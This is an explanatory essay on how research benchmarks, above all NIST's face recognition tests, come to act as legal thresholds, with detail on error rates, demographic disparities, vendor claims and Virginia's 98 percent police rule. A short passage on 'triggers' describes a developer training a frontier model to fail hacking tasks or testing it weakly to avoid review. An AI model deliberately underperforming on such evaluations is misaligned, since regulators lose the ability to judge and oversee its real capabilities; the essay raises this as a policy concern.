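# When Research Benchmarks Become De Facto Regulatory Thresholds

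## What a research evaluation is and how its numbers become rules

In 2022 Virginia passed a law that let police use face recognition software only if it had scored at least 98 percent true positives in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government measurement laboratory. The law expired on 1 July 2026 (Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, *2026 Legislative Update*, 2026). NIST runs the test to learn how well the technology works, not to license products.

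A *research evaluation* is a test meant to measure the state of a technology and guide its development. Often a government body runs it on many systems at once. The results are scores, which are easy to reuse for other purposes. When a legislature, purchasing office or court uses a score to decide what people may buy, use or release, the score becomes a *de facto threshold*, meaning it has the effect of a rule although no one set it through a rule-making process designed for that purpose. This has happened with systems that recognise faces and fingerprints, transcribe speech and search documents. It is now happening with *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced ones of their time.

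### How a research evaluation works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces much of the benchmarking method to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA funded much early AI research, and researchers promised it a great deal. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work the agency supported, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Projects like this fell far short of their goals, and DARPA had no good way to tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what researchers call the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same narrow problem, builds systems with the same public data, and is scored on data they have not seen.

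A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, is the reusable core of a research evaluation. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide it into four parts: a task, data with a portion reserved for scoring, a metric (the formula that turns answers into a score) and a public ranking. NIST's face recognition tests follow this pattern but supply no data for building systems. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the procedure for developers. A company sends NIST finished software. NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its own machines as on the company's, times it, runs it on hidden photographs, and publishes its error rates beside those of other entrants. The software may not adapt to the photographs or contact an outside server, because NIST wants to mimic real use, where customers almost always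 run such software as delivered.

Hidden data makes cheating harder, and published comparisons give companies a reason to improve. A research director at IDEMIA, which sells identity systems, credited the tests with part of face recognition's progress over two decades, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

Buyers used benchmarks from the start. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recounts that benchmarks began as measures of computer hardware that helped customers choose between products. Public buyers relied on them most, because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly. Research benchmarks get their authority from researchers' adoption of them, which requires no vote. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) includes this adoption in its definition of a benchmark,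 which says that a community of researchers has taken it up as a shared basis for comparing methods.

### Conformance tests and standards

A research evaluation measures performance on a scale, while a *conformance test* is designed to decide whether a product meets a written requirement. NIST does both, and Romine listed them as separate jobs in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, his January 2020 testimony to a congressional committee. NIST maintains a standard data format, used by 160 countries, for exchanging fingerprints and face images, and a tester can check whether a product follows it. NIST's accuracy tests have no written requirement to check against. They produce tables of error rates, and the reader must judge how much error is too much.

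NIST does expect buyers to read those tables. Romine told the committee that NIST's evaluations had guided government purchases. But the reports also carry a disclaimer. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), for instance, states that naming a product does not imply endorsement, or that the product is the best available for the purpose. NIST offers the figures as evidence for a decision, but under a law with a minimum score, the figures themselves determine the decision.

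A *standard* here is a written agreement on how to carry out a technical process. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) adopts NIST's definition, under which experts in the subject develop the standard and a recognised professional body typically approves it. To reach agreement, the International Organization for Standardization uses strict voting procedures, rules on balanced representation and policies for dealing with opposing views, while the Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus".

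Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials now invoke AI evaluations as if they were agreed standards. In other technical fields, they write, people agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it, but in AI the evaluation comes first and then stands in for a standard that no one has agreed on. They call this confusion the "standards metaphor" and think it shifts power to whoever builds the evaluation, who is then treated as a standard-setter. The companies that sell AI also build many of its evaluations, so they gain authority on child safety, elections or bias at the expense of people who know those subjects. And because benchmarks multiply with little agreement on which suits which purpose, a company can choose the ones that make its products look good.

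Most of the examples Abdu and Jacobs give are about language. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that its AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than aeroplane and car testing, and asked for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read his testimony as a case for delaying regulation, but it could just as well be a plea for better-founded regulation.

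This kind of evidence shows how officials and companies talk, but we can only infer from it what regulators do. It also applies most strongly to evaluations that companies write for themselves. NIST sells no face recognition software, so the criticism about self-interest mostly doesn't apply to it, but the criticism about missing deliberation does. A legislature may debate whether to require 98 percent, but a small technical team had already chosen the photographs and the metric with a different question in mind. Abdu and Jacobs concede that industry has often steered standards bodies to serve its own interests too, and they doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem. They propose agreeing on the standard first, with experts in the harm and the people the system affects, and then building the test.

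### Two error rates and a match threshold

A face recognition system compares two photographs and returns a number for how similar the faces are. The National Academies, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), stress that this number is not a probability. Developers use their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000. Someone therefore has to choose a *match threshold*, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. This threshold is a system setting, not a legal limit.

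Suppose a tester runs 1,000 searches for people who are in a database and 10,000 searches for people who are not. The *true positive rate*, or recall, is the share of the 1,000 in which the system finds the right person. The *false positive rate* is the share of the 10,000 in which it reports a match although there is no one to find. With invented figures, one and the same algorithm might perform like this:

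| Match threshold | Right person found, of 1,000 | True positive rate | Searches with a false match, of 10,000 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 990 | 99% | 500 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 980 | 98% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 940 | 94% | 10 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false matches. If the threshold is below every possible score, the system reports everyone in the database on every search, and its true positive rate is 100 percent. So a true positive rate means very little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. NIST's identification tests account for this by counting misses at a threshold that limits the false positive rate to 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 searches, as the Bipartisan Policy Center explains in *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

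A user cannot work out from the two rates alone how often a match will be correct. Suppose a casino uses a system with the error rates in the middle row of the table to screen 10,000 visitors, 10 of whom are known card-sharps. The system will catch about 10 of them and flag about 100 innocent visitors, so roughly ten in eleven alarms will be false. The National Academies note that police investigators usually set no threshold. Their system returns a list of the most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the database, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them match, so error rates at a fixed threshold describe only part of the process.

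### How a score gains force

A lawmaker who wants to require "accurate" software needs a measurable standard to put in the law, and a federal laboratory has already published a number. Regulators are also short of expertise. They find it hard to dispute AI companies' assessments of themselves because the technical and legal vocabularies often do not match, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. Using an outside score seems to let them avoid that dispute.

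A test score becomes a rule most directly when a statute names the test, as Virginia's did. If the laboratory later swaps in harder photographs, the legal requirement becomes stricter without a vote. A purchasing office can also turn scores into a list of approved products. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) gave police chiefs and sheriffs such a list and noted that inclusion was not an endorsement. That list was based on a statute, but a large enough buyer can influence a market with a list even without a statute.

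Courts work case by case. A judge who must decide whether a party searched its files thoroughly, or whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, will look for an outside measure, and later litigants are likely to cite a figure that one judge has accepted. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) write that tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, is the legal domain most likely to cover injuries from AI. They think the policy debate focuses on regulatory compliance and misses how standards function in tort law.

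A score can gain force without any legal act. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to evaluate frontier models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Carvao (2026) reported in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. The companies may have signed because they wanted the government's expertise, not because they felt threatened. But once most large developers accept a test, any developer that does not take it has to explain why to customers and legislators, and the test starts to work like a requirement. The same pressure could build around the US classified benchmark for frontier AI models.

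### Pass marks and triggers

How a borrowed score changes developers' behaviour depends on whether they want to land above or below the line. A *pass mark* is a score that a system must reach before anyone may use it, so developers gain by scoring high. They can do this by building a better system, but also by training it on material that resembles the test, entering a specially tuned version that customers never receive, or lobbying for an easier dataset. In *There's No Free Benchmark*, a study of benchmarks for legal AI, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of capture, dilution and abuse.

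A *trigger* is a score that brings extra duties or review, so a developer may benefit from a low score. For example, a rule might require a security review of any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. A developer who wants to avoid the review might test the model with poor tools and few attempts, or train it to fail such tasks.

The usual protection, hidden test data, guards well against inflated scores, because a system that cannot do the tasks has no easy way to fake the answers. It does almost nothing against deflated scores, because a system that can answer correctly can also answer wrongly. A regulator who relies on a trigger therefore needs to know how hard the tester tried to get correct answers, which cannot be inferred from the score.

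A developer may also have reasons to want both a high and a low score on the same test. Abdu and Jacobs observe that evaluations serve both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A developer may want customers to see a high programming score and regulators to see a low hacking score, although the underlying skills overlap considerably. If the tasks overlap too, a regulator can ask about a suspicious gap between the scores.

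### Goodhart's law and construct validity

Both distortions are cases of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in 1997, writing that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. NIST guards against a mild version of this. Grother and colleagues told developers that they could enter only one algorithm every four months, partly to slow developers' tuning to the test data. Each score reveals a little about the data even when the dataset is hidden, so a developer who could submit daily would keep whatever changes raised the score and end up with software fitted to NIST's photographs.

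Goodhart's law describes a tendency but not how strong it is. Face recognition improved greatly while companies competed for places in NIST's rankings, and the gains showed on photographs the developers had not seen. A score becomes less reliable the more easily someone can raise or lower it without changing what the system can do.

A score can mislead even when nobody games it, if the test doesn't measure what its users think it measures. Whether it does is a question of *construct validity*, a concept that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. OpenAI's GPT-4 made headlines by passing the bar exam, but Abdu and Jacobs point out that practicing law is different from passing the exam.

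Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. They write it as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. To infer only that a system will do about as well on fresh data of the same kind, it is enough that the test data are independent of the system, are a random sample from the relevant population, and are sufficiently numerous. Stronger inferences need further assumptions, each supported by its own evidence, and where that evidence is weak, the claim has to be narrower.

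A face recognition algorithm's true positive rate on passport-style photographs supports a prediction about other passport-style photographs. Predicting that police will identify the right suspect from a shop's security camera also requires assuming that the camera's images are as good and that an officer will review the candidates with care. The National Academies report that accuracy falls sharply when the photographs are not standardised and the subject does not cooperate. The algorithm's error rate also does not measure what an officer does after the match. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that involved a mistaken face match. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, similarly argue that static benchmarks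 for AI in general reveal little about real-world performance, and they want the law to require evaluation that continues after a system is in use.

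## How NIST tests face recognition and why buyers rely on it

The US government was testing face recognition before companies had much of it to sell. In September 1993 a Defense Department counterdrug technology office launched FERET, the Face Recognition Technology programme. According to NIST's history of the programme, the first phase was meant to establish whether automatic face recognition was viable and to set a baseline for measuring progress. FERET gave researchers some photographs for developing their algorithms and held others back for testing, and its final collection contained 14,051. NIST's report on the September 1996 test lists its objectives as assessing the state of the art, identifying areas for future research and measuring the algorithms' performance. The sponsors hoped that police, security and intelligence staff would eventually use the technology, but purchasing was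 not among the test's objectives.

FERET ended in 1997, companies brought products to market, and in 2000 the government held its first Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). The test measured accuracy on photographs and also evaluated products in access control, where a system decides whom to let in. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 then required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, which recognise people by physical features. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that P. Jonathon Phillips, who had been FERET's technical agent, worked on the next round at NIST under that mandate. DARPA and the counterdrug office also took part, according to the announcement reproduced in Cover Pages' *Commerce's NIST Reports Significant Advances Made in Facial Recognition Technology* (2003). Ten companies entered, and their software had to process 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people. According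 to NIST's report, the purpose of this round was to assess whether systems could meet the requirements of large, real-world applications, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know than anything FERET tested.

From 2017, NIST reported results about once a month instead of in occasional rounds. NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated) explains that the agency split the programme in two in 2023. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that processes face images for other purposes, such as estimating age.

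Government agencies that use face recognition also provide photographs and support for NIST's tests. The photographs in NIST's 2019 work came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. NIST also acknowledged support from US Customs and Border Protection for a test on air travel. These agencies have good reason to rely on NIST scores, and more reason than a shop or a city police force, because NIST tests the software on photographs much like their own.

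### What happens to a submission

A company or university that wants a score must first sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). The agreement bars anonymous entry and lets a developer withdraw without a record only until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes the results under the developer's name, good or bad. This protects buyers because a company can't have NIST test its software privately and then reveal only the flattering scores.

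A developer sends NIST its algorithm as a pre-compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST returns it for repair. Grother and colleagues warn in their answers to developers' questions that if NIST catches a submission trying to contact an outside server, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. To enter the search test, a developer must first demonstrate high accuracy at comparing pairs of photographs, according to NIST (2019).

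When NIST obtains new photographs, it normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on them. Grother and colleagues concede that an older algorithm could outperform its successors and still be missing from the main results page. A buyer who installed that older algorithm would have to look for its scores in the archived reports.

### Verification and search

*One-to-one verification* compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport. *One-to-many search* compares one photograph with a gallery of photographs to find out who the person is.

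To score verification, NIST collects the software's similarity scores for many pairs of photographs that show the same person and many pairs that show different people. At a match threshold *T*, the two error rates are:

- *False non-match rate*, FNMR(*T*) = same-person pairs that score below *T* ÷ all same-person pairs
- *False match rate*, FMR(*T*) = different-person pairs that score *T* or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

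The false non-match rate is 100 percent minus the true positive rate, and the false match rate is the false positive rate for pairs. Developers score similarity on different scales, so NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm produces a chosen false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000. It then reports the share of genuine pairs the algorithm misses at that threshold, which gives readers a single number for ranking the algorithms.

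A low error rate in verification can still mean frequent errors in search. Suppose a search compares the new photograph with each of *N* people in the gallery, and each comparison has a false match rate *f*. If the comparisons are independent, someone who isn't in the gallery has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of matching at least one person who is. With *f* at one in a million and a gallery of 1.6 million, the chance is about 80 percent. To reduce these false matches, an operator would have to raise the threshold, and the system would then miss more of the people it should find. The formula doesn't hold for search algorithms that do more than repeat pairwise comparisons, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* calls for separate search tests.

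Search error rates also depend on whether the test applies a threshold or only ranks candidates. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which enters the tests, gives two results from before the 2023 split for the company's own algorithm, both on the same gallery of 12 million mugshots. With a threshold that limited false alarms to 3 in 1,000 searches, the algorithm missed 0.65 percent of the people it should have found. When NIST counted only whether the right person came first on the candidate list, it missed 0.13 percent. The second figure suits an investigation in which a person checks every candidate, but it would badly mislead a buyer who wanted an automatic alarm.

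### Current scores

NIST's verification table lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarised it as of 19 October 2026:

| Photographs compared | False match rate fixed at | Lowest false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
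| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, head angle differing by 45 degrees or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

On mugshots, the best algorithm fails to match about one genuine pair in 500. On kiosk photographs, at the same false match rate, the best algorithm fails on one in 30 and the median algorithm on about one in eight. An unattended machine takes the kiosk photographs. Many show the face tilted downward, some cut part of it off, and some have other people in the background, even though the travellers were cooperating with the camera.

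Verification scores can be compared directly only at the same false match rate, and the border rows of the table use a stricter rate than the mugshot rows. The gap between the best and the median algorithm grows as the pictures get worse, so buyers with poor photographs have much more reason to study the table than buyers with good ones, who can choose among hundreds of adequate products.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

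By 2019 many people were saying that face recognition was racially biased, often citing studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested recognition itself in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, visa portraits, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshot records gave each person's race. The others gave country of birth, so the team used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable though imperfect stand-in for race.

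The team kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone. Most academic studies had instead compared groups at equal false match rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. That method hides any difference in false match rates between groups, and it doesn't reflect how the technology is used, since the vast majority of working systems apply one threshold to everyone.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Some algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although the team did not investigate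 causes. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. According to NIST's news release, searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women. But some developers' search algorithms, including one from Idemia, showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

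The industry replied that false match rates can differ by a large ratio and still be tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 percent for any demographic group in the mugshots, and cites a rate of 0.025 percent for Black men as an example. This reply is fair for unlocking a phone but much weaker for searches. At that rate, an algorithm making 10,000 comparisons would produce at least one false match about 92 percent of the time, by the formula above. A sensible operator would choose a stricter threshold for such a search, but using one threshold for everyone would still leave some groups with more false matches than others.

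Grother and colleagues also saw a problem in their own programme. NIST had been sending developers of verification software data on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would reduce them. But the tests mainly rewarded developers for reducing missed matches overall. The table ranks algorithms by misses at one overall false match rate, so a company does not move up by evening out false matches between groups. The team therefore planned to publish figures to push developers towards equal false match rates across groups.

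NIST now publishes error rates for different demographic groups. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000 when comparing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It then calculates separate rates for 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age groups and two sexes. For each algorithm, one table lists the best and worst groups, the ratio between their rates, and a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality often used for income. A second table covers missed matches, which often result from bad lighting or a badly placed camera. False match rates can differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent, so better cameras alone won't remove the disparity.

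### How buyers and sellers use the results

Few buyers could produce numbers like these themselves. Only governments and large technology companies have big collections of accurately labelled faces, according to *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025). One of these researchers spent about 200 hours labelling some 61,000 images by hand, and NIST's 2019 study used roughly 300 times as many. Knott and colleagues criticise NIST's tests on several grounds but still call its results the best data available.

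Virginia is the clearest example of this reliance, because its purchasing office based its list of permitted police software on a NIST score. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from sellers. Biometric vendors increasingly use NIST results to show their performance to government agencies and businesses, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*. Companies probably wouldn't put rankings in their headlines if customers ignored them, but advertising doesn't show how much an agency weighed a ranking against price or technical support.

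ROC (2025), a US vendor, announced that a NIST ranking confirmed its position as the "trusted backbone" for high-stakes identity operations worldwide. Incode, which sells identity verification, ranked between 9th and 16th for lowest miss rate in five search tests. It called itself "#1" among providers of a full identity verification service, a category it chose and that excluded most of the companies ranked above it.

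NIST allows companies to publicise their scores provided they state that the results are not an endorsement and link to the test's website. The text of an August 2026 announcement by IDEMIA Public Security (2026) does not include that statement. In the announcement, the company reports first place in most of the search scenarios and a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives, and tells users that they can therefore be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations.

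NIST's test can't support IDEMIA's assurance, which treats a ranking against competitors as a legal judgement about a product. The test measures error rates and does not check compliance with any regulation. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that no one had ever formally specified how much demographic difference was tolerable in any biometric application. A company's fairness ranking doesn't show whether it would meet a limit that a regulator later sets, and even the top-ranked company could fall short.

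### Gaps between the test and the purchase

A company may sell different software from the version NIST tested. NIST's agreement requires a stable, working submission, but not one that the company sells or uses, and Grother and colleagues call the 2019 entries prototypes. A company can submit its newest research algorithm while its customers run last year's. It can also sell a product with extra components that change the results, such as a camera and a face detector tuned for speed. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions* reports that IPVM, a trade publication on security cameras, tested commercial systems under realistic conditions and found significant differences between vendors' claims and actual accuracy. That finding doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of lighting, camera angles and installation.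 The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, because the NIST score would not have reflected either.

Algorithms near the top of the table differ little in accuracy. On mugshots, Neurotechnology misses 0.22 percent of genuine pairs and the leader misses 0.20 percent, a difference of two in 10,000. NIST can measure a gap this small because its mugshot collection covers more than a million people, but a buyer would probably gain more from a better camera. An algorithm can also rank much lower and still miss few pairs. Iris ID came 112th in one border category while missing about 1 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A tender that required a top-ten rank would exclude it even if that error rate were good enough for the job.

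NIST's test does not cover cloud services, because they process photographs on the vendor's computers and NIST runs software on its own machines with no outside connection. Vendors could submit a stand-alone version, but then NIST would be testing something other than the service. Knott and colleagues built a test for five such services, including Amazon Rekognition and Tencent's. They collected recent photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes from the web and had each service judge whether pairs of faces matched. Search results for a name often include other people, so the method assumes the largest cluster of matching faces shows the person named. It then scores the services against those labels.

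The resulting error rates agreed closely with those based on the 200 hours of hand labelling, even though the method relied partly on the services' own output to grade them. The services were less accurate for Asian women. Knott and colleagues also present their method as a remedy for another weakness, that outsiders can't check NIST's secret photographs for hidden flaws and have to trust NIST's reputation.

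Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argue more broadly in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that accuracy figures as high as 99.95 percent mislead people about live surveillance. They give three reasons. Test photographs lack the rain, crowds, blur and sunglasses of street footage. Test galleries hold no more than 12 million people, while some systems search hundreds of millions of faces. And test datasets don't represent the people police will scan, especially children.

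The objection about image quality is the best supported. NIST's kiosk results show how fast errors rise as image quality falls, and the 2019 study used no images from video surveillance. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) illustrates that the pictures Philadelphia police publish when they seek help identifying suspects are often dark, blurred, low in resolution and taken from the side. The study also found no comprehensive evaluation of accuracy by race and gender on images of such quality. Grother and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism in 2019, noting that many government systems use standardised portraits and that false match rates differed between groups even in good photographs. Their answer defends the test for passports and mugshots, but not for police searches that use faces from street cameras.

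The objection about gallery size has a sound basis, since more faces mean more chances of a false match. But how much accuracy falls depends on the algorithm. In the 2019 study, several algorithms had false positive rates that were roughly independent of gallery size.

Canmetin and colleagues suggest that high-stakes uses may need legally binding accuracy thresholds, based on tests that resemble those uses.

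### Did the tests improve the technology?

Face recognition became much more accurate while NIST was testing it. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) cites NIST's finding that search became 20 times more accurate between 2014 and 2018. NIST slides from 2020 show that missed matches in verification fell from about 10 percent to below 1 percent, at a false match rate of one in a million. Progress has continued, and IDEMIA reports that it has cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission.

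Grother and colleagues attributed the gains to well-funded AI research, a type of neural network suited to images, huge sets of labelled faces from the web and faster processors. All of these would have existed without NIST. NIST added a comparison on photographs that developers hadn't seen, under rules that stopped them from hiding bad results. Grother and colleagues also listed wider use of benchmarks among the things likely to bring further gains.

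In 2019 NIST's team complained that developers had little incentive to equalise false positives. After NIST began publishing summary measures of the differences, at least one leading company, Idemia, was advertising its position on fairness. This shows that companies will compete on what NIST reports, which gives NIST considerable influence over which errors they try to fix. It doesn't prove that the new table changed Idemia's software, because Idemia had already done well on fairness in 2019.

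Grother and colleagues at NIST advise each system owner to know its particular algorithm. They write that an owner will usually learn something by testing the version it runs with its own photographs, perhaps with help from a specialist laboratory. Britain's Home Office has done something similar. Its *Summary* (2025) reports that it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the Idemia algorithm intended for a new national police matching service.

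## Virginia's 98 percent rule for police face recognition

Virginia's score requirement replaced a near-total ban. The newspaper *The Virginian-Pilot* had found that gang detectives in Norfolk, without city leaders' knowledge, were using a Clearview AI app to identify suspects. The app matches faces against images the company has gathered from social media. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate, drafted the ban in response, and no legislator voted against it, according to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*.

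The resulting act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021), took effect on 1 July 2021. Local and campus police could buy or use face recognition only if another statute expressly allowed it. Any such statute had to keep the system under the "exclusive control" of the police force and require a warrant for access to its data. EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out in its notice *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) that the control condition ruled out Clearview and other commercial products, and that the State Police could continue as before.

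### From ban to score

The following year, Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator from Fairfax County, introduced Senate Bill 741 to let local police use the technology again, without a warrant. He told Pope (2022), in *Despite some opposition, facial recognition measure moves forward*, that Fairfax police had already run more than 12,000 searches, that the courts could not handle that many warrant requests, and that police need no warrant to hold a line-up. Delegate Glenn Davis, a Republican, argued that officers already looked through hundreds of social media photographs by hand and that the software would only speed this up.

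The opponents also came from both parties. Senator Ryan McDougle, a Republican, thought the bill too permissive. Delegate Marcia Price, a Democrat, cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to grainy footage of a shop theft. She said that when Williams denied the theft, an officer replied that the computer said he did it. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports the debate. Fifty-four delegates and 27 senators supported the bill, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), and it became law on 27 April 2022.

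Clearview hired six lobbyists to encourage lawmakers to legalise police use of face recognition, according to the *Virginia Mercury*, a local news site cited in *Virginia Plans to Relax Police Facial Recognition Ban* (Weiss, 2022). Weiss adds that Clearview would meet the bill's 98 percent threshold on its most recent NIST results. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* credits the lobbyists with part of the push for the new law. Neither article shows that they proposed the threshold, but the new terms suited the company because the bill dropped the control condition that had excluded it and added a test it could already pass.

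The bill became tougher in one respect on its way through the legislature. Under a House committee draft of 24 February, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 741* (2022), the State Police only had to write a model policy for other forces. The final act applied the same NIST clause to the State Police as to everyone else. Governor Glenn Youngkin also amended the bill, but the ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, said his changes addressed none of its concerns.

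### The statutory test

The act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), gave the job of approving software to the state's purchasing office, the Division of Purchases and Supply. It set these conditions:

- NIST must have evaluated the technology in its Face Recognition Vendor Test.
- In a NIST report on that test, the algorithms must have found 98 percent or more of true matches on at least one dataset "relevant to the application".
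- The algorithms must have shown "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

Vendors also had to supply NIST results every year to confirm that they still complied. NIST's tables list miss rates, so the second condition meant a miss rate of no more than 2 percent. The act named the NIST test programme on which these requirements were based. NIST split and renamed the programme in 2023, but the old name stayed in the statute, and the purchasing office was still using it in 2025.

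Several published summaries misstate the second condition. Insurance Journal reported that software needed 98 percent accuracy across all demographic groups, and Biometric Update described a maximum error rate of 2 percent regardless of group. Even the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which trains the state's prosecutors and police, wrote in 2026 that the score had to hold "across all demographic groups".

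Under the rule's actual wording, a 98 percent average is enough. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 genuine pairs, 9,000 from one group and 1,000 from another. An algorithm that misses 1 percent of the first group's pairs and 10 percent of the second's misses 190 in all, so its true positive rate is 98.1 percent. It meets the 98 percent requirement as written but would fail the test that the summaries describe. It would also meet the third condition only if an official considered a gap of nine percentage points minimal.

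### The approved list

By August 2024 the state had approved 15 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. The Virginia Department of General Services, whose purchasing office chose the algorithms, explained the selection in a directive to police chiefs and sheriffs on 30 June 2025. Every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent true positives on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one verification test, or on three datasets in its one-to-many search test.

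The department's rule was stricter than the statute, which required only one dataset. In the October 2026 verification results that Neurotechnology summarised, the median miss rate was below 2 percent for three of the six kinds of comparison, and the best miss rate was below 2 percent for every kind except kiosk photographs. Under the statute, a vendor could rely on its easiest dataset, but a vendor that needs five will probably have to do well on some of the harder pictures. The directive does not explain the choice of five and three, nor does it match datasets to police tasks, although the statute required them to be relevant. It repeats the condition about demographic variation without giving a number.

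The list names specific versions, such as clearviewai-001, idemia-010 and idemia-011. The department told police to confirm with the vendor that their software used the approved version. It also excluded vendors barred from state contracts under the state's technology policy and let police request a review of an unlisted algorithm.

Naming versions addresses one weakness of NIST scores, which is that a company may sell something other than what it submitted. But products also change after purchase. The State Police had a DataWorks Plus system that ran an algorithm by Rank One Computing. Their report for 2022 named the algorithm as RankOne-014 and noted that routine maintenance updated it automatically. By 2024 they were reporting RankOne-015. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) records these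 changes. A force with such a product would have to repeat the check after every update, relying on the vendor's word each time.

### What the score omits

The statute set a minimum true positive rate but no limit on false positives, so it did not fully specify how accurate an algorithm had to be. NIST's methods partly filled this gap, but only for algorithms that qualified through one-to-one tests, in which NIST fixes the false match rate.

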